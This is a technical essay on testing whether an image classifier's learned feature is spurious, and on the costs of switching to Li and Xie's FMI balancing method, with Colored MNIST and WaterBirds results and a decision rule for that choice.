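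A wider margin requires a smaller sample. In a worked example from UC Davis Health, a success rate of 85% and a margin of 10 points require 219 people per group. Even a small true difference increases the sample needed. If precision falls from 90% to 88%, the more general formula in Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare 2 Proportions* gives about 1,860 images for a 5-point margin. Because that formula squares the distance between the true difference and the margin, it wrongly returns a sample size even when the true difference lies outside the margin. This happens in the calculator's own example, where the proportions are 65% and 85%, a difference of 20 points, and the margin is 5 points.

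With several predicted classes, the model should pass only if every class does. This rule needs no Bonferroni correction, because one failure is enough to withhold the pass, but the rule lowers the power. With two classes and 617 images per class from each environment, a sound model passes both tests 64% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 767 images per class from each environment.

*Conditional equivalence testing* explains that too wide a margin makes a claim of equivalence meaningless, while too narrow a margin makes equivalence hard to establish. Watson and colleagues use a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 in their examples, but stress that the margin should be chosen on clinical and ethical grounds. That range would allow precision to fall from 90% to 75%, even though the error rate would rise from 10% to 25%. For Li and Xie's check, the margin should be clearly smaller than the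 gap between the same environments for a model trained only on the suspected feature.

Some outcomes that pass the ordinary test fail this one. In the earlier example, with 160 of 200 training images and 144 of 200 validation images correct, the 90% interval for the fall in accuracy runs from 1 to 15 points, so the test does not establish equivalence within 5 points or even 10. It also does not establish that the feature is spurious, so the result is undecided.

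Equivalence testing doesn't help when the validation environment is uninformative. A colour classifier has equal precision in two environments with the same colour-flip rate, so it is as likely to pass as a shape classifier with the same precision. In the 200 cases above, suppose an equivalence test has 80% power when precision is equal, and every informative environment produces a gap at least as large as the margin. At most 3 of the 60 spurious features in informative environments would pass, along with 32 of the 40 in uninformative environments and 80 of the 100 causal features. The probability that a feature is spurious, given that it passed, would then be about 30%, only slightly below the 32% from the ordinary test.

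### How FMI works

FMI trains two networks on data from the training environment. Li and Xie's algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Update the first network on the whole batch, as in ERM.
3. Sort the images by the first network's predicted class. Within each class, drop images at random until both labels are equally common.
4. Update the second network on the remaining images.

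After training, the user keeps the second network. In most of their experiments, Li and Xie trained both networks together for 5,000 steps.

At e = 0.1, a first network that classifies by colour assigns the green images to class 1, and 90% of them have label 1. Step 3 keeps the 10% with label 0 and an equal number with label 1. Colour then no longer predicts the label, but shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time, because step 3 selects images only by colour and label. The second network can therefore lower its loss only by using shape.

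This kind of balancing predates FMI. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes a version that shrinks every group of training examples to the size of the smallest. That method requires a record of each example's group, such as the background of each photograph. FMI uses the first network's predictions instead, so nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance.

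The balancing discards 80% of the images at e = 0.1, which matters when data are scarce. On the version of Colored MNIST in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), a model trained on grey images, so that it could not exploit colour, scored 82.0% with 500 training images and 93.0% with 2,000.

Balancing can also fail when data are plentiful. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, added a band of red or blue noise to MNIST digits and linked the band's colour to the label. They measured accuracy on images without that link. Balancing the training data raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 88.0%, and accuracy on the worst-performing group from 38.0% to 83.6%. When the images also contained a green cross linked to the label, and the balancing ignored it, worst-group accuracy was 55.5%. It was 0.0% when the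 band's colour depended on the label and the other factor jointly. Li and Xie leave the case of several spurious features to future work.

### FMI's guarantee and the label-noise lemma

Li and Xie's Theorem 1 states that FMI achieves the lowest possible worst-case error across all environments. The theorem relies on the earlier assumptions about label noise, interventions and the range of feature values. It also requires that this range include a region around zero and that the first network base its predictions on the spurious feature.

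The proof starts from a lemma that no linear classifier can have an error rate below the label-noise rate q in any environment. Suppose a classifier agrees with the noiseless labelling rule on a share a of the images. It is wrong with probability q on those and 1 − q on the rest, so its error rate is

a·q + (1 − a)(1 − q),

which is at least q because q is below one half.

Colored MNIST contradicts the lemma. Its label-noise rate is 25%, but a classifier that uses only colour has an error rate of 10% at e = 0.1. The calculation fails because the noise rate is different on the images where the classifier departs from the rule. The colour is copied from the label after the flip, so it carries information about whether a flip occurred. At e = 0.1, 75% of green 7s have flipped labels.

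Li and Xie adapted the proof from *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021), which assumes that the noise is independent of both the causal and the spurious feature. Li and Xie require independence only from the causal feature, so that their theory also covers cases like Colored MNIST, where the spurious feature holds extra information about the label, but the lemma is false in those cases.

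Restoring the stronger assumption makes the lemma hold but creates another problem. A first network with the lowest possible error must then agree with the noiseless rule on every training image. It can rely on the background only if every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Its only errors are then on mislabelled images. After balancing, half of the images in each predicted class are mislabelled, so the animal's shape no longer predicts the label either. Without label noise, the first network makes no errors and there is nothing to balance. So the proof doesn't establish that FMI works, with or without label noise.

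FMI can still work if the first network falls short of the lowest possible error. Li and Xie's best results come from a problem where this happens, the cow-and-camel test in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021). The inputs are lists of numbers, half describing the animal and half the background, and the animal's numbers are a hundred times smaller. The animal's numbers determine the label perfectly, but a network needs large weights to use them, so ordinary training relies on the background, which matches the animal in 95% to 99% of cases. The remaining cases are the counterexamples FMI needs. With the background numbers shuffled in the test data, Li and Xie report an error rate of zero for FMI and an average of 41% to 45% for ERM on the two versions of the problem.

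Ahuja and colleagues argue that in most datasets labelled by people, the causal features carry all the available information about the label. If so, FMI often depends on the first network learning a shortcut and then failing to improve on it, and no theorem here guarantees that this will happen. FMI is therefore best treated as a heuristic and judged by its results.

### What the two mistakes cost

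Li and Xie's Colored MNIST results include cases where ERM learns colour and cases where it should learn shape. In each case, they trained on a mixture of two environments and tested on the third. The table compares what ideal networks would learn with the published accuracies. The first accuracy in each cell is for models chosen on held-out images from the training environments. The second is for leave-one-domain-out selection, which trains on all but one training environment and validates on the one left out.

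| Training environments | Test environment | ERM should follow | FMI should follow | ERM accuracy | FMI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.9 | Colour | Shape | 10.3%, 10.0% | 28.0%, 57.9% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.2 | Shape | Neither | 72.9%, 53.3% | 51.3%, 47.5% |
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.1 | Shape | Colour, reversed | 71.6%, 49.9% | 22.3%, 27.0% |

The last row is the mixture for which the goodness-of-fit test favours ERM. Shape predicts the label better than colour there, so the first network should rely on it, and FMI then balances the data so that shape no longer predicts the label. This leaves only a weak link between red and label 1, and a network that relied on that link would be right only 10% of the time at e = 0.1. In the middle row, colour is uninformative in the training mixture, so balancing shape leaves no informative feature, and FMI's accuracy is close to chance.

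Li and Xie suggest that FMI underperforms here because it loses training samples, and that more iterations would solve the problem. A shortage of samples would explain accuracy near 50%, but not 22.3%. If the second network is learning the reversed colour link, more training should lower its accuracy further.

FMI is therefore a risky response to a false alarm, because it removes whatever the first network learned, whether spurious or causal. If the test rejects a sound tumour detector because the disease is rarer at the second hospital, FMI will train a replacement not to use the tumour's appearance.

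Not all of the results fit this account. The theory assumes the first network has finished learning, so training it fully beforehand should help. But when Li and Xie trained the first network for 5,000 steps before starting the second, FMI's accuracy at e = 0.9 fell to 10.1% with training-environment selection, no better than ERM's. Its accuracy at e = 0.1 rose to 58.6%. They report that training the networks together generally works better, but don't explain why.

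The choice of selection method can matter as much as the choice between ERM and FMI. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that an algorithm without a selection method is incomplete. When Li and Xie trained FMI at e = 0.05 and tested it at e = 0.95, it scored 21.4% with selection on training-environment data and 69.1% with selection on the test environment. FMI can reach the second figure, but a real user can't count on it because they have no labels from the future environment. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) finds that noisy labels and nuisance features can make accuracy in training negatively correlated with accuracy elsewhere. Selection on training-environment data can then favour the shortcut.

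The WaterBirds results add little. FMI scored 64.8% and ERM 54.8%. The best rival, a version of CausIRL, scored 68.6%, although Li and Xie write that FMI "consistently outperforms other methods". FMI's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.0 points over five runs. If the test images all show landbirds, as the main text implies, a model that always answered "landbird" would score 100%.

### A decision rule

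Let p be the probability, after the test, that the learned feature is spurious. Let G be the expected benefit of switching to FMI if the feature is spurious, and L the expected loss from switching if it is causal. Switching is better on average when p·G > (1 − p)·L, or equivalently when

p > L / (L + G).

The Colored MNIST accuracies give rough values for G and L if we take e = 0.9 as the case where ERM learned the spurious feature and e = 0.1 as the case where it learned the causal one.

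| Model selection | G, in points of accuracy | L, in points of accuracy | Switch to FMI if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training images | 17.7 | 49.3 | 74% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 47.9 | 22.9 | 32% |

After a rejection in the original example, p is 92% and switching is better under both selection methods. If frequent false alarms reduce p to 70%, switching is better only with leave-one-domain-out selection. After a pass, p is just under 32%. Keeping ERM is then clearly better if selection uses held-out training images, but the two options are nearly equal with leave-one-domain-out selection.

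These values of G assume that the colour link reverses when the model is in use. If the link stays as it was in training, a colour classifier does better than a shape classifier. An ideal shape model is 15 points less accurate than a colour model at e = 0.1, and 65 points more accurate at e = 0.9. Even a user who is certain that the feature is spurious should therefore switch only if the chance of a reversal is above about 19%, assuming those are the only two possibilities and only accuracy matters. In medicine, a missed cancer may matter far more than an unnecessary scan, and G and L should reflect that.

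Collecting another environment is often better than choosing at once. Suppose the model has passed once and the leave-one-domain-out accuracy losses apply. Keeping ERM and switching then each have an expected loss of about 15 points of accuracy. If the user first tests the model in a second environment, which has an independent 60% chance of being informative, the expected loss falls to about 7.5 points. The user keeps ERM if the model passes again, which lowers p to 18%, and switches if it fails, which raises p to 84%. The extra test is therefore worth roughly 7.7 points of accuracy, which the user can weigh against the price of the labels.

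The new environment can instead be used for training if it breaks the suspected link. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) compares two ways of adding a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. The number of environments mattered less than whether one of them reversed the usual link between colour and label. Worst-case accuracy stayed far below the median when the added environment kept that link, but was much closer to it when the link was reversed.

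A user who has a few unlabelled images from the place where the model will run could also try the method in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), which trains for good performance across a range of plausible target distributions. It improved on ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds but only 6.6 on Colored MNIST. A user who can do none of this may still keep the ERM model for settings where the suspected link is known to hold, and regularly check labelled samples from those settings.

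### Why a replacement needs fresh validation data

After a rejection, the user can train FMI and test it on the same validation images with limited harm if FMI used only training-environment data and there is just one version of it. If the user tries different settings until one passes, or picks the version with the highest accuracy on those images, the pass is partly a result of the search, as it is when someone searches for a checkpoint that passes. Testing on new images from the same environment corrects for lucky fits to the old sample, but the choice still depended on that environment.

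The replacement may also rely on a different shortcut. In the earlier example of digits with both a colour and a border, an ERM model that relies on colour fails the test when only the colours change. FMI uses balancing to remove the colour shortcut, so the second network may rely on the border instead and pass, however many new images the user draws from that environment.

The user should therefore ask what else the second network could be relying on, and test the network in an environment where that link has changed. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) recommends comparing algorithms on several test environments, and the same precaution applies to a replacement model. The user can, for example, reserve an environment from the start and not look at its labels until they have chosen the final model.
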